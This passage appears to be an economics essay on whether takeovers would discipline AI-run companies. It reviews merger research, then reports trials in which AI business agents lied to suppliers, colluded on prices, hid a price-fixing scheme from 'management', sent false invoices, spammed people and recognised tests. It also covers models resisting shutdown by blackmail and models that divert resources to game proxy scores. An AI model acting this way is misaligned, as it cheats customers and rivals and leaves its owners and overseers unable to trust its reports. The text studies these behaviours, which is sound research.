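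Most of the damage may not show up in price changes at the announcement. *Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2012) compares companies that won bidding contests with the companies they beat. Its American sample had 112 winners and 121 losers from contests between 1985 and 2012. Winners' and losers' shares had moved closely together for three years before the contest, so the losers reasonably indicate how the winners would have done without the purchase. Over the three years after the merger, the winners' shares did 24 percent worse than the losers'. In a smaller international sample, the gap was 14 percent.

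The winners' share prices barely moved when the winners announced their bids, and the reaction didn't predict how the shares would do later. That weakens every study that relies on announcement reactions, including those by Mitchell and Lehn and by Morck and colleagues. Hostile bids were the only type of deal followed by significantly larger losses, which counts against the view that hostile bidders are the disciplined ones.

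These results favor the view that winning bidders pay too much, but they don't show why. Managers might want a bigger company or be overconfident. Bidders can also overpay when their estimates are honest but imperfect. If five companies estimate what a target is worth, the one with the highest estimate tends to win, and its estimate is probably too high. Close contests are also atypical, because rivalry drives up the price.

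Savor and Lu (2009), in *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?*, found the opposite for buyers that offer their own shares for a target. Those whose bids failed for reasons outside their control did significantly worse afterwards than those whose bids succeeded. They argue that overvalued companies benefit their long-term shareholders by swapping shares for real assets before the share price falls. Growth can therefore benefit the buyer's shareholders even if the buyer runs the target no better, but the target's shareholders bear the loss if they keep the shares they receive.

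*Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a recent law review article, argues that decades of research have found no lasting gains from mergers on average, except perhaps in small deals, and that the best explanation is managers' freedom to ignore their shareholders. It concludes that the evidence discredits hostile takeovers as a check on managers. That conclusion is too strong, because most of the evidence concerns friendly mergers, and a buyer that overpays can still fire the target's managers. For takeovers to discipline managers, managers must expect a bid when they waste money, but the bid doesn't have to turn out well for the bidder.

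### Buying in order not to be bought

The threat of a takeover can itself cause growth. Gary Gorton, Matthias Kahl and Richard Rosen argued in *Eat or Be Eaten* (2009) that managers who want to keep their jobs may buy other companies to make their own too large to take over. Browne and Rosengren had mentioned the same danger two decades earlier.

An industry might have three companies, worth $10 billion, $9 billion and $8 billion, each able to buy only a smaller one. The managers of the $9 billion company expect the largest company to bid for them next year. If they buy the smallest company now, they will run about $17 billion of assets, and the $10 billion company can no longer buy them. They keep their jobs even if they overpay by $1 billion, but their shareholders lose that $1 billion as well as the premium the largest company would have paid. If the largest company were worth $100 billion,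 the purchase wouldn't protect the managers, and they would have less reason to make it. Defensive buying is therefore most likely among companies of similar size.

Mitchell's figures are consistent with this but can't establish it. Of the 280 companies that made large acquisitions, 77 (28 percent) became targets, compared with 45 percent of the 878 that made none. Timing explains part of the gap, because a company bought in 1981 could not make acquisitions afterward.

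This undermines the simple version of Manne's argument, that a stronger takeover threat makes managers behave better. A manager can respond to the threat by raising the share price or by making the firm bigger, and an AI manager that wanted to stay in control would presumably compare how hard each would be. The valuation ratio in Marris's model doesn't account for size as a defense. If size alone deters bidders, growth-seeking managers become safer as their firms grow, even as the ratio falls.

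### What happened when states made takeovers harder

The threat of a takeover is harder to measure than takeovers themselves, but in the 1980s many American states passed laws against hostile takeovers, which let economists compare companies in those states with companies elsewhere.

In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied the effects of laws that make a hostile buyer wait several years before merging with its target. Protected companies paid their workers more, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profits fell. This supports the view that the threat of takeover keeps managers working. But managers who felt safer did not build more, contrary to what Marris would have predicted. They seem to have wanted to avoid trouble, a motive that an AI manager might not share.

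In *Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (2017), Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Davidoff Solomon examined whether 17 kinds of takeover law had reduced hostile bids between 1965 and 2014. The waiting-period laws had no discernible effect on the number of hostile bids, which makes the earlier result hard to interpret. Laws requiring bidders to pay all shareholders a fair price did reduce them. Companies with more legal protection were worth less, as supporters of takeovers would expect, but their shareholders received higher premiums when a bid came.

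Between 14 and 16 October 1987, as Congress moved to restrict takeovers, the American stock market fell by 10.44 percent. Mitchell argues that the proposed restrictions contributed to the fall and may have helped to trigger the crash on 19 October. Investors had other worries that week, so it is hard to say how much the proposal mattered. Even if it caused the whole fall, the size of the fall wouldn't show how much takeovers discipline managers. The $70 company that trades at $77.50 because investors hope for a bid would lose almost 10 percent if that hope disappeared, even if its managers behaved no worse.

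### What carries over to AI-run bidders

The market for corporate control has favored both value and size, though the evidence that it favors size is more consistent. For a time in the 1980s, when raiders could borrow heavily and investors had turned against conglomerates, it punished managers who had expanded by buying the wrong businesses. In other periods it has mostly removed smaller companies, and it has allowed buyers to overpay on a very large scale. Nobody has shown that new owners generally make a company grow more slowly than the old ones did.

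Some of this should apply whoever runs the bidders. A low price attracts any buyer, and a very large company is hard to afford. Both effects depend more on arithmetic than on human psychology, so size would probably protect an AI-run company that pursues growth, as it has protected human managers.

Break-ups are less certain to restrain growth-seeking managers when every bidder is run by AI. Bhide found that raiders often sold the parts of a diversified company to private firms and partnerships. If AI-run growth-seekers were the main buyers instead, a raider could still profit from splitting up a company, and the company's shareholders would still get their premium, but each part would join another expanding company.

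Whether AI bidders would repeat the buyers' losses, and to what extent, depends on what caused them. If human managers overpaid because they were overconfident, a well-calibrated AI bidder should do better. It could also correct for the tendency of the bidder with the highest estimate of a target's value to win. If managers overpaid because they wanted size and other people bore the cost, an AI bidder with the same goal would repeat the losses knowingly.

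Better data on takeovers among human-run companies could settle part of this question. Once a buyer absorbs a company, the company usually stops publishing separate accounts, so researchers can't see whether its old spending continued. They would need records of investment, returns and cash paid to the parent for individual factories and divisions, covering several years before and after each takeover. They could then compare companies that changed hands with similar companies whose bidders narrowly failed. If growth projects with poor returns stopped only where the takeover succeeded, that would be good evidence that takeovers discipline growth-seeking managers.

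Before each bid, an AI-run bidder could file with a regulator the highest price it would pay, its forecast of the cash the target would produce, and its investment plan, a record that human bidders rarely leave. Anyone with access could then estimate the target's value by discounting the forecast cash at the return investors require. If the bidder's highest price regularly exceeded that value, it was pursuing something other than its shareholders' financial gain.

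## What AI managers pursue when they run a business

In Marris's theory, managers want growth because size brings them salary, power and status, none of which obviously matters to an AI system. An AI manager might seek growth anyway. It might also seek profit, do whatever its owners ask, or pursue a proxy score, a measure meant to track what the owners want that does so imperfectly. By December 2026, several groups had let AI systems run small businesses, some real and some simulated. All were far too small to attract a bidder, and none had scattered shareholders, but they provide most of the direct evidence of what an AI system does when given a goal and someone else's money.

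### Mistakes and generosity in Project Vend

The Claude model that ran the shop in Anthropic's office was instructed, "Your task is to generate profits," as Willison quotes in *Project Vend*. The shop lost money at first. The model turned down $100 for a product worth $15, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money*. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports.

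These losses probably have different explanations. Refusing $100 hurt both the shop and the customer, so it looks like a plain mistake. Selling the cubes cheaply hurt the shop but pleased the customers. A manager whose errors keep favoring the same people may have a goal that its owner didn't give it.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools and opened machines in New York and London. *Project Vend* (2026) reports that weeks with a loss became rare, but that the shopkeeper's "eagerness to please" still let some of the staff exploit it. Greater skill had removed most of its mistakes but not its generosity. Anthropic hadn't trained the model to keep a shop, so the habit probably came from its training as an assistant. This is the clearest case in these trials of an AI manager in a real business acting against its owner's interests for something nobody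 had asked for, though it was trying to please customers rather than build an empire.

### A vending machine for a simulated year

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI-testing company Andon Labs, an AI system runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance. Suppliers may cheat, deliveries may fail and customers may want refunds. By September 2026 the best average score was GPT-6 Astra's $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Even the best system ended with only about a quarter of that, so a low balance is poor evidence that a system was pursuing something other than profit.

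Some AI systems cheated to make more money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the system had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. By this standard, all three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once took the prices it had paid, cut them by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most customers' refund requests and wrote itself a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

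An owner who looked only at the bank balance would not have objected to any of this. In one run, Opus 5.5 invented a price and a new supplier matched it, so the lie saved money. The systems were pursuing the goal in their instructions with too few scruples. This is closer to amoral drift than to growth-seeking, and it supports the argument that owners want more than a high share price.

However, a system could score well without cheating. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. A company could therefore have both profit and honesty if it chose the right system. But Opus 5.5 stopped colluding and earned less than its predecessor, averaging $9,235 compared with $11,182.

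In another version of the test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). They paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, waited for the others to agree, and then charged $2.14. Opus sold no water the next day. When Opus cut its price to $2.14, Sol complained to "management", an email address that acknowledged every report but took no action.

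Opus had told Sol that it wouldn't report the original trick. It was willing to keep a price-fixing scheme from its supposed superiors, which is a small example of how an AI manager's owners could know less than its competitors do. Opus later broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to the Japanese site TechFeed.

The instructions may have encouraged this. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes the goal as making more money than the other models. Under that goal, earning $8,000 while rivals earn $7,000 is better than earning $10,000 while a rival earns $11,000, though shareholders would normally prefer the $10,000. Boards that judge an AI manager against its competitors could create the same problem without noticing.

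TechFeed reports that Opus 5 also went into wholesaling without being told to, and offered rival operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Several earlier Claude models had used their control of supplies in a similar way, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. Wholesaling is the closest any AI manager in the trials came to expanding on its own initiative. But it was also a sensible way to make money and weaken competitors, so an AI that cared only about its assigned goal might have done it too. A test for a preference for growth would have to offer an expansion that reduced profit.

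These findings may not fully carry over to real companies. TechFeed reports that five days before Andon Labs published the Opus 5 results, Anthropic said the model deceived people less often than its other recent models. The two companies used different tests, and a system that rarely deceives in one setting may do so often in another. Systems can also recognize that they are being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered reading the paper about the benchmark. The model suspected that bankrupt suppliers were traps and complaining customers were exam questions, placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, and finished twelfth.

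### Real customers and real losses

That suspicion is less reasonable with real businesses, although the results have been worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the system took over a phone app with 61 users and the instruction "Grow this business as much as possible, now." Over 24 hours, it lied at times and spammed a good deal. It ended with 66 users and no new revenue, and its cash had fallen from $350 to $250.50, or about $20 for each new user. The system was pursuing growth in a sense, but its prompt had told it to.

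Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) changed the instruction to making as much money as possible and gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for work it hadn't done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them. Bottleneck Labs voided the false invoices, which came to $12,431, and none of the models earned anything. Most of them spent the majority of their time asleep, one for over 40 hours without a break, and none showed an appetite for expansion.

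In December 2026 Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported on a more careful contest. Three AI systems each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and 77 hours to make a profit. The rules, listed in Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models.

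| AI system | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra won by hardly trading. It spent about $65 per business on advertising, asked for human help 21 times, and read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served. Andon Labs concluded that Astra had worked out that doing nothing would pay best, although 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) notes that Andon Labs attributed Astra's view more to pessimism than to data. Astra still had $911 of the average $1,000 at the end, which managers who wanted growth for its own sake would have spent.

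Fable is harder to judge. One of its businesses, which printed programs for funerals, took in $338 and lost $503, so it must have spent about $841. Fable may have been bad at advertising, it may have been investing sensibly in a business that needed more than 77 hours to become profitable, or it may have cared more about sales than profit. The accounts would look the same in all three cases, and the owner of a much larger company, or a bidder for it, would have the same trouble telling them apart.

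The systems also differed in how they treated rules. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't have, while Fable refused to give a false birth date. If such differences persist in systems that run large companies, owners will have a real choice of managers, which supports the case for takeovers and for boards equally.

### Goals that nobody wrote down

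In these trials, AI systems pursued money or growth only when someone had told them to. What they did without instruction was mixed, and included generosity to customers, long idle periods, timidity and a move into wholesaling. This counts against the view that takeovers would only replace one growth-seeking AI management with another, which depends on AI managers generally favoring growth. It is more encouraging for people who rely on boards, since a board can quickly rewrite an instruction. But a system that makes $9,000 from a vending machine may reveal little about how a far more capable one would manage billions of dollars.

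Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that models in some tests have also tried to avoid being shut down or replaced, including by blackmail.

Unwritten goals can come from training. Andon Labs argues in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that models misbehave when their training rewards it and then find excuses. Brennan, Lo and Zhao model the first part of this argument mathematically in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026). They imagine many copies of an AI system that must each choose between completing a task and following a rule. Only the copies that choose what the environment rewards are copied again. If the environment rewards only completed tasks, copies that care about nothing else do best, but they all disappear the first time it rewards following the rule instead.

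The model is highly simplified, and the experiments use only small neural networks. Still, it gives a reason to ask how a company chose its AI manager. Developers who select systems by their bank balances should expect systems that pursue bank balances. Directors who keep whichever system reports the fastest revenue growth may turn systems that had no preference for growth into managers that seek it. Replacing the manager through a takeover wouldn't help much if the bidder had chosen its own system the same way.

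### When market prices restrain an AI manager

An AI manager with the wrong goal may still behave fairly well if acting on that goal costs the company a lot of profit. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a company whose owners hand over computing capacity to an AI system. The system diverts some of it to a task the owners didn't authorize, such as passing performance tests without doing the work. It chooses the amount of diversion, b, that makes this sum as large as possible:

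m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b)

- A is the company's total AI capacity, so A − b is what remains for useful work.
- Π(A − b) is the profit the company expects from that useful work.
- f(b) is the proxy score from the unauthorized task. It rises with b, but by less and less.
- X is the total diversion by all companies, and m(X) is the fraction of profits that people can expect to keep after allowing for a loss that hits everyone.

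The AI system pursues both profit and its score, while the owners want only profit. The owners know the system's goals but can't control how it uses the capacity. The system diverts capacity to raising its score until the expected profit lost from diverting another unit would equal the weight it gives to the resulting gain in score. If it gives the score little enough weight, it diverts nothing, even though its goals still differ from the owners'.

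Falling wages limit how much AI systems divert. If the AI systems at every company divert more, people have less useful AI to work with, so companies want fewer workers at the current wage, and the wage falls until everyone has a job again. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Diverting another unit then costs the company more, so the AI systems stop sooner than they otherwise would. No one has to supervise them, but workers bear part of the cost of this restraint through lower wages.

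A shared risk weakens the restraint. In the model, diversion makes a common disaster more likely, perhaps because AI systems interfere with other companies' computers. If the disaster has probability q and leaves people with a fraction ρ of their income, then:

m = 1 − q + ρq

A 10 percent chance of losing half of all income makes m equal to 0.95. A dollar of profit is worth 95 cents to the AI system, but its test scores count for as much as before. The system therefore diverts more resources from profit to test scores, which makes the loss of income more likely and reduces the value of profit further.

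If the link between diversion and disaster is strong enough, the same economy can settle at more than one level of diversion. In one of Pinter's illustrations, AI systems might divert about 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity, depending on what they expect the others to do. By the paper's formulas, people's expected income is about 86 percent of its level without diversion in the first case, and less than 2 percent in the last.

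Pinter finds much milder results at the paper's central parameter values. Diversion is between 1.01 and 6.63 percent of capacity, the chance of a common loss is between 0.10 and 1.33 percent, and there is only one possible outcome. The values are estimates from four AI models, each asked three times, rather than measurements. According to the paper, the low diversion is mostly an assumption the models made at the start. Asking AI systems how far people can trust AI systems is also an obvious problem. In two of the 36 other scenarios the models supplied, the chance of a common loss was about 68 and 83 percent.

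Pinter's model contains no takeovers, but its assumptions allow a rough calculation of what they could add. In the version with central values, a single company's profit rises with the fourth root of its useful AI capacity, if wages stay the same. Diverting 6.63 percent of capacity then costs its owners only about 1.7 percent of profit. A bidder who needs a 25 percent gain would not bid until profit had fallen by 20 percent, and by then the AI system would have diverted 59 percent of capacity. On these assumptions, nearly all the restraint on diversion comes from ordinary prices, and takeovers matter only in extreme cases.

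That helps the optimists only if growth-seeking resembles the diversion in the model. Wages fall in the model because diverted capacity employs nobody. A growth-seeking AI manager would use its capacity to build factories and hire people to work in them, so wages might rise instead. In the model, higher wages make useful AI less profitable and encourage diversion. The restraint Pinter describes might therefore not apply to Marris's problem, although confirming this would require extending the model.

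In one version of the model, owners can also pay for checks that make cheating on the score less rewarding. When all companies shift a little money from AI capacity to checking, people are better off because diversion and the shared risk both fall. This supports the case for boards, which could order such checks without waiting for a bid.

### Which AI systems survive

Pinter treats the AI system's goals as fixed. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask which goals would last if AI systems that gathered more resources were copied more often. Each copy in their model can either help people, which uses a fraction c of the resources it could have spent on making more copies, or keep everything for itself. People reward a copy that helps with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, and the reward is a fraction B of a copy's normal resources.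 The difference between the two probabilities, r = 2s − 1, is zero if people reward both kinds equally.

If people reward helpful copies more often, and the extra reward covers the cost of helping, selection favors copies that always help:

rB ≥ c

Suppose helping people uses 10 percent of a copy's resources. If people direct their rewards correctly 80 percent of the time, r is 0.6 and the reward has to be at least 17 percent. At 55 percent, r is 0.1 and the reward has to match everything the copy would normally earn. At 50 percent, no reward is large enough. Helping people may make them richer and better able to support AI, but selfish copies benefit from that just as much without using their own resources to help.

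Some helpfulness can also survive as insurance, because copies of the same system share software and hardware. One fault may stop them all, and people may restore the helpful ones first. But if such faults occur in 2 percent of periods and helping still costs 10 percent, selection favors helping at most 20 percent of the time. To get any help, people have to direct their repairs correctly more than 85.5 percent of the time, and they need to be even more accurate if the system can repair itself.

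Lo and Zhao also doubt that people would keep up the effort of telling helpful systems from selfish ones. Everyone shares the benefits, so each person would rather leave the work to others. Harsh penalties aren't a simple alternative, because when people judge imperfectly, penalties can favor systems that only look helpful.

### What this asks of owners who choose between bids

In a market for corporate control, shareholders help to decide which AI systems spread, because a successful bidder's system gets another company to run. Suppose an AI-run bidder that would pay its owners what they are due offers $85 a share, and a growth-seeking rival offers $88. A shareholder who sells for cash gets $3 more from the rival and is unaffected by how it then runs the company. If shareholders always take the highest cash price, bidders get no reward for treating their owners well, and r is zero in Lo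 and Zhao's model. If Mueller was right that growth-seekers tend to outbid others, r is negative, which is worse than any case in the model.

This is better support than the trials for the view that takeovers replace one growth-seeking manager with another. It requires only some variety among AI systems and a market in which the ones that bid most gain more companies, so the systems don't have to want growth from the start. Lo and Zhao wrote about copies of AI models, though, and applying the result to companies is an inference. No data yet show AI-run companies spreading in this way.

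Owners could do more to reward good management when they finance a bidder than when they sell to one. In the Marris example, investors value a company run for shareholders at 1.45 times its capital and one run for growth at 1.16 times. The company run for shareholders can therefore sell new shares for 25 percent more per dollar of capital, which makes it easier to pay for takeovers. An investor who identifies such a company early also profits personally, and so is less tempted to leave the work to others. This is a good reason to think that the problem is milder for investors than for the people in Lo and Zhao's model.

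A company that buys others with retained profits depends less on investors, much as an AI system that can repair itself depends less on people. If a rule required the company to pay out those profits, it would have to ask investors to fund its acquisitions, and they could refuse. The coevolution model therefore supports payout rules and careful financing more than it supports takeover bids.

Activist funds could help by studying bidders as well as targets. But they would have to prefer the $85 bidder to the $88 one, and a fund that plans to sell its shares has no obvious reason to take the lower price.

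### An experiment with companies and bidders

No trial so far has let AI-run companies buy one another. Skyfall AI's plan would test one AI manager at one company, with no rival bidder. According to IBTimes UK, the plan includes handing hiring and customer management over to the AI.

A better experiment would put perhaps 100 AI-run companies in a simulated economy, with people holding the shares and keeping some of the money their companies paid out. Each manager would choose among projects, some returning more than shareholders could earn elsewhere and some returning less. The experimenters would tell a third of the managers to maximize value for shareholders, a third to grow the company, and a third simply to run the company well. In half the runs, AI-run bidders with the same mix of instructions could make offers for the companies.

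The researchers could tell incompetence from a wrong goal by asking each system, in a separate session, to rank the same projects by their value to shareholders. A manager that ranks a project last and then funds it isn't mistaken about its value. The results for managers told simply to run the company well would matter most, because any growth-seeking among them would have to come from something other than the prompt.

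This would be a fair test of takeovers. If companies stopped funding bad projects after a change of control, and unsold companies also stopped to avoid a bid, the results would strongly support Manne's argument. If the new managers kept funding bad projects, the results would strongly support the recycling argument instead. The experimenters could also let shareholders vote on some bids and sell individually in others, to see how often they accept a higher price from a manager they would vote against.

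AI systems that suspect they are being tested might behave differently, so a smaller version should use real businesses. Forty online shops at $50,000 each would cost $2 million, twice what Skyfall plans to spend on one company. The shops would need to run for years rather than 77 hours, because a manager who overinvests usually looks good at first.

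## Whether AI-run bidders would be real rivals

Takeovers protect shareholders only if some bidder could run the company better than its current manager, and they pay shareholders well only if other bidders push up the price. AI-run bidders might lack the differences that human bidders naturally have, because a handful of developers could supply the systems that run all the bidders and the companies they bid for.

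### When the bidder would do the same thing

Suppose an AI system runs the company whose shares trade at $70, and a bidder uses the same model with the same instructions. With the same factories and information, the bidder would make roughly the same decisions, so a share would still be worth about $70 after the takeover. The gap between price and potential that Manne's theory relies on would not exist. The bidder would lose the $2.50 a share that the bid costs, so nobody would make one.

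This is true whether the model runs companies very well or wastes 30 percent of their value. If it wastes that value, shareholders can't tell from the share price, because $70 is the right price for a company that nobody available could run better.

Companies that use the same model can still differ in their instructions, data, capital and other assets. Instructions are the easiest of these to change. A bidder that told the model to maximize payouts could get more value from a company than a board that had told it to expand. But the target's board could make the same change at almost no cost, so a takeover would help only if the board were unwilling to make it.

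A bidder's data may matter more than its model. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that once companies can copy skilled workers, their advantage will lie in knowledge of their own industry. General Motors could clone the equivalent of Tesla's engineers, but it would still lack the millions of hours of driving data that trained Tesla's software. A bidder with better data could therefore improve a target even if both used the same model. Cheaper capital or a spare power plant could also justify a purchase. But these are reasons to buy well-run companies as well as badly run ones, so takeovers made for these reasons put less pressure on managers to do a good job.

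### What rivals add to the price

Suppose each bidder could make the $70 share worth some amount between $70 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and that one bidder's ability says nothing about another's. In an open auction the winner pays the second-highest valuation. Put the valuations on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, n of them divide the scale into n + 1 equal gaps, two of which lie above the second-highest valuation. The expected price is therefore:

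(n − 1) / (n + 1)

With open bids, the average price is 0.33 with two bidders and 0.67 with five, or $80 and $90 a share. Sealed bids give the same average, as *Open vs. Sealed* (2026) shows in an analysis of cryptocurrency auctions, because bidders who can't see their rivals' offers bid less than their own valuations.

| Independent bidders | Expected price | Expected value under the winner | Expected profit per bidder, before costs |
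|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $80.00 | $90.00 | $5.00 |
| 3 | $85.00 | $92.50 | $2.50 |
| 5 | $90.00 | $95.00 | $1.00 |
| 7 | $92.50 | $96.25 | $0.54 |

The last column limits how many bidders will take part. If each must spend $2.50 a share before it knows what it could do with the company, a third bidder only breaks even and a fourth stays away. If AI cuts the cost to $0.50, there is room for seven, and the expected price rises from $85 to $92.50. (The example ignores the free-rider problem and resistance from the board, either of which could raise the price.)

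The gain depends on the bidders being different. Suppose two bidders run the same model and both conclude that they could make a $70 share worth $90. If they compete, they bid the price up to $90, and the sellers get the whole $20 improvement. If they both hold back, one of them might buy the company for $71 a share, and the sellers get only $1 of it.

Rivalry could also fail even if no bidder holds back. A second bidder that expects the price to reach $90 knows that it will make nothing and lose its costs, so it may not enter, which leaves the first bidder with no competition.

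Sellers can lose even when both bidders enter and neither deliberately holds back. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, consider two bids, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The higher bid averages 2/3 if the bids are independent but only 1/2 if they are always identical, since the second bid then adds nothing. On the $70 to $100 scale, those averages are $90 and $85. This assumes that each bidder still bids as if its rival were independent. Bidders who knew they had the same valuation could eliminate this difference by competing.

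Xu and colleagues also measured how alike real AI bidders are. They gave 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts each, and had the resulting 60 bidders value made-up orders for 200 rounds at each of five randomness settings. After they removed the effect of public information about the orders, bids from two copies of one model had a correlation of 0.053, and bids from different models had a correlation of almost exactly zero. Even the 0.053 is small. If bids follow a bell curve, it shrinks the gap between the higher of two bids and the average by less than 3 percent. But bidders for a real company would also share public information, and a takeover involves a much longer chain of judgments than pricing an order.

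Using different models doesn't guarantee independent estimates either. Xu and colleagues cite work by Spiro that found correlations of 0.77 to 0.78 between the forecasting errors of three separately developed models. Suppose five bidders' estimates of a share's value are typically off by $10. If the errors were independent, the average of the five would typically be off by about $4.50. With a correlation of 0.77, it would be off by about $9, so five estimates would be little better than one. If all the bidders underestimated what better management could achieve, nobody would bid and a bad manager would stay. If they all overestimated it, the winner's owners would overpay, and they couldn't detect the mistake by comparing their estimate with their rivals'.

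### Do AI bidders hold back?

The experiment closest to a takeover contest is in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two copies of GPT-4 bid against each other for the same item 300 times. Each was told what the item was worth to it, and the value was the same for both, so competition should have given the seller the full value.

The result depended on one phrase in the prompt. When the prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, each model made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value, which left the seller with about 77 percent. When the reminder was instead that higher bids win more often, the seller got nearly 99 percent. Neither prompt suggested cooperating. There were only 24 runs, on a model that was already a year old in March 2024. But when the researchers repeated a related pricing experiment with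 GPT-5.2, profits were still a little under halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

Most of the other evidence also concerns sellers setting prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) told copies of the DeepSeek-R1 model to maximize profit in a simulated market and changed one factor at a time.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
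|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one caring only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One with full data on its rival's prices, one with less | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Differences in patience and data made the AI sellers compete harder, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. If this carries over to takeovers, a fund that must return its investors' money in five years would be a real rival to a company with no such deadline, even if both used the same AI model.

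It is less clear that different models make better rivals. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in each market and ran 11 combinations of cheap models from four developers 20 times each. Four Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, four Gemini sellers 72 percent and four DeepSeek sellers 24 percent. Four GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above what even a monopolist would charge. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Only the market with one seller running each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, and markets containing Gemini were more collusive.

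Lee's results also suggest that the number of bidders can't be relied on to prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion had largely faded with four or five sellers, but four of Lee's Claude sellers sustained it easily. Both teams used small or fairly old models, and Lee set the models' reasoning to the minimum, so the exact figures probably don't apply to the systems that would run a $50 billion bid.

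High prices can come from incompetence as well as collusion. In a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers, human traders usually settle close to the competitive price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that AI agents do so less reliably. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that AI sellers colluded more when they could message each other, but often earned less when they did. Incompetent bidders could hurt a target's shareholders by underbidding, or help them by overpaying.

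### Taking turns

These experiments repeat the same sale hundreds of times. A company usually comes up for sale once, so a bidder that lets a rival win can't try again in the next round. But the same bidders may meet over many companies, and they can take turns winning. *A Small Collusion is All You Need* (2025) describes bidders doing this in cryptocurrency auctions, each choosing not to compete with the other in exchange for the same favor.

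Whether this could work in takeovers depends on how often good targets appear. Suppose n equally able bidders take turns buying companies cheaply, and every target is worth the same to them. A bidder who jumps the queue gains one company, but after that everyone competes and nobody makes a profit. Let d be the value today of a dollar that arrives at the time of the next sale. Even the bidder with the longest wait does better to be patient if:

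dⁿ⁻¹ + dⁿ > 1

With two bidders and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the arrangement holds as long as a good target comes along at least every five years. With five bidders, one must come along at least every 19 months or so. Large takeovers are much more common than that, so waiting times between targets offer little protection against the arrangement. A single bidder outside it offers better protection, because that bidder can break the arrangement by offering more. A target's board can also refuse to sell at $71, but it needs an estimate of the company's value that doesn't come from the bidders' model.

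AI-run bidders could also divide industries among themselves. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two AI-run companies sold the same two products. Without exchanging messages, each withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Bidders that did the same might leave all the banks to one and all the railways to another, which would look like sensible specialization and would partly be so.

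There is less evidence on whether AI systems favor similar systems. Lee cites Papachristou and Yuan, who found that language models forming networks preferred links to similar models. The models lost nothing by choosing similar partners in that test, whereas an AI manager that recommended a copy's $88 bid over a different model's $90 bid would cost its shareholders $2 a share. Lee also reports a later experiment, based on the one by Lin and colleagues, in which companies chose how much to sell rather than what to charge. Pairs of the same model did not collude more strongly than mixed pairs. This limited evidence suggests that shared habits are a bigger danger than loyalty.

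### One AI system behind many companies

Copies of an AI model that work for different companies can still act separately. Less rivalry remains if one AI system directs many companies at once. Pinter extends the model of diverted computing capacity to this case by having a few controllers each decide how much capacity to divert at a whole group of companies. Each controller adds up its clients' profits and its own proxy scores.

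An independent AI system treats wages and the risk of a common disaster as beyond its influence. A controller that serves a fraction α of all companies does not. In its calculations, it multiplies the profit from another unit of useful work by this factor:

1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ

- ℓ and γ measure how strongly output responds to labor and to useful AI.
- a is the AI capacity doing useful work.
- e is the proportional fall in the income people can expect to keep when AI systems divert one more unit.

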